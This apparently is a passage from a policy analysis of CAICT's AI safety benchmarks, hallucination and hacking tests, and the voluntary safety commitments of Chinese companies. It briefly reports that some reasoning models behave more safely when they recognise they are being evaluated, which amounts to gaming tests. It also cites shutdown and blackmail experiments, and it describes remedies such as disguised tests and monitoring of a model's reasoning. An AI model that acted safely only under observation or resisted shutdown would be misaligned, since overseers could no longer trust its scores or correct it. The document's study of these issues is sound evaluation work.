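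PACEbench, a test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions, comes closer to measuring ability. Models try to break into networks of several machines, some with real defences. None of the seven models in the 2025 study got past those defences, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat.

That conclusion was soon outdated. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would wait two more weeks to release the weights of GLM-5.3, the files people need to run the model themselves. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAICT had identified this danger a year earlier, but its 2025 ratings are of almost no use in judging a model this capable.

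### The wider benchmark

The coding test belongs to CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched with AIIA in April 2024. More than 30 organisations took part. The benchmark has over a million test items in three areas: legal and political "red lines", data security, and social ethics. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers five areas: content, protection, applications, particular settings, and frontier risks. CAICT's January 2026 report describes this structure but gives no scores for frontier risks.

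CAICT usually publishes results quarterly. For the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). The next update covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. He later withdrew the criticism because he had missed the coding tests.

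CAICT describes two kinds of hallucination test. One compares a model's answers with established facts. The other checks whether an answer fits what the user supplied, so a contract summary that adds a clause not in the original would fail. CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% in language models and above 30% in multimodal ones. In one set of results, all 15 models were over 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. These rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so they don't show how often a model makes things up in ordinary use.

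Reasoning models raised a new problem because they write out their working before they answer, and a filter that checks only the final answer would miss sensitive content in that working. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. The rate therefore tripled, but ChinAI's account doesn't include the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

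### What does "15 to 30 percent" measure?

In April 2026 CAICT said mainstream large language models worldwide still had "15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address. The World Internet Conference, which published the remark, doesn't explain what the percentage measures, and no definition is readily available.

The 15% to 30% figure could mean that models gave unsafe answers to that share of test prompts. This seems the most likely reading, because CAICT reports many of its other results this way. The figure could also mean that developers had not yet fixed that share of the problems they knew about. A company could halve either share without changing the other.

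Even under the first interpretation, the figure would depend on the prompts, because deliberate attacks produce far more failures than everyday questions. The figure is a reasonable warning that problems are common, but nobody can use it to measure progress without knowing how CAICT arrived at it.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024 CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) and released them through AIIA. Twenty-two companies had signed by January 2026. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. They "largely mirror" promises by companies elsewhere, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

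In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done to meet six commitments. CAICT counted 43 practices, an average of fewer than three per company, including organising safety teams, attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and planning for emergencies. CAICT proposes outside testing to verify such disclosures, which suggests that nobody had systematically checked them.

The same month, CAICT led the launch of a broader version of the commitments at WAIC through CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against misuse of AI in high-risk fields. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, so he had a leading role in both versions.

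A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had called that conference an early test of whether CnAISDA would lead to concrete commitments. The framework is fairly concrete about procedure. For example, companies should name a person responsible for safety and red-team their models before each release or update. It is vague about results, because each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines and the framework specifies no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A developer could therefore run every test, find serious problems and still release the model without clearly violating the framework.

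### Loss of control and weapons

CAICT has covered AI-assisted hacking from the start. Its 2018 framework listed attacks that use AI among the risks to networks, and the 2025 coding tests measured part of that risk. CAICT addressed loss of control later. The 2021 white paper touched on it only in calls for controllable products and caution about general intelligence. The April 2024 benchmark went further, with test topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

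CAICT's November 2025 report on AI safety ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from customer service chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over a general intelligence gets "medium-low" priority. CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

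This is a sensible way to allocate a testing budget for this year's products. It works less well for a danger that could arrive before the defences are ready, because it treats low "technological maturity" as a reason to wait. CAICT's next report, in January 2026, expresses more concern. It cites the shutdown and blackmail experiments and warns that "value alignment", getting a model to act on the values its developers intended, can fail.

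It also describes a problem for CAICT's own tests. Researchers have found that some reasoning models behave more safely when they recognise that they are being evaluated, so a good score may partly reflect a model's ability to spot a test. CAICT points to several possible remedies, mostly from American researchers. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is being tested, disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task, or monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

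The largest gap concerns biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. AI Safety in China found no discussion of them in the November report, which surprised it because Yu had publicly stressed their importance. Three days after that report came out, the Chinese government warned in a white paper on arms control that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were growing. CAICT's January report discusses the subject only briefly, noting for example that it is hard to calculate how likely people are to use AI for biological or chemical weapons.

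CAICT explained these priorities in the November report by saying that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

### What Chinese law requires

China's binding rules mostly concern public services and their content. Before launching a generative AI service, a company must complete a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. It must also label what the service generates. A technical standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets safety baselines for such services. China has no general AI law, and its rules don't require regular red-teaming of the most advanced models, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained in an interview quoted by ChinAI. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September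 2025, is non-binding guidance that emphasises transparency, data protection and cooperation between industries and countries. Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, called it a shift "from reactive regulation to proactive governance" (Li, 2025, *AI future depends as much on responsible governance as technology, experts say*). CAICT's tests can cover risks that the binding rules leave out, such as a coding model writing malware when asked, but they can't force developers to fix the problems they find.

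### How far can a voluntary scheme be trusted?

The companies with the most dangerous products may have the least reason to register, but CAICT has some leverage over them. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, CAICT probably has a high degree of influence over the industry through AIIA. A company that deals with MIIT may also not want to refuse an institute under the ministry. This leverage could get a reluctant company to take a test, but it is less likely to make the company abandon a profitable release.

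Another objection is that the companies being tested belong to the alliance behind the tests. CAICT and an Alibaba subsidiary jointly own the copyright to Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), and Alibaba made most of the coding models that CAICT rated in 2025. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that helped test DeepSeek's R1, also develops its own models.

The coding results are the best evidence against this concern. CAICT rated at least five Alibaba models medium or high risk despite the relationship. Industry involvement may also keep the tests up to date. Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that only CAICT's was regularly updated, which he later attributed partly to its work with AIIA. The other two had barely changed in more than a year.

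The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an MIIT institute like CAICT, has started building its own benchmark because it considers current frameworks inadequate, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. CAICT says that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. A second benchmark could expose weaknesses in CAICT's, but it could also let companies choose the easier test.

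Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass them. The lack of public results is harder to defend. Anonymous scores may persuade nervous companies to take part, but CAICT did not need the developers' cooperation to rate those 15 coding models, because anyone can download an open-source model and test it.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) names the models it tests when it publishes results. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release and compared its hacking ability with that of a named American model. CAISI may be biased, since it was judging a rival country's product. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong Ting argues for tests that third parties can run and others can repeat. To repeat a test,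 outsiders need to know at least which model each score belongs to. A company choosing among the 15 coding models can't tell from the anonymous ratings which two CAICT considered high risk.
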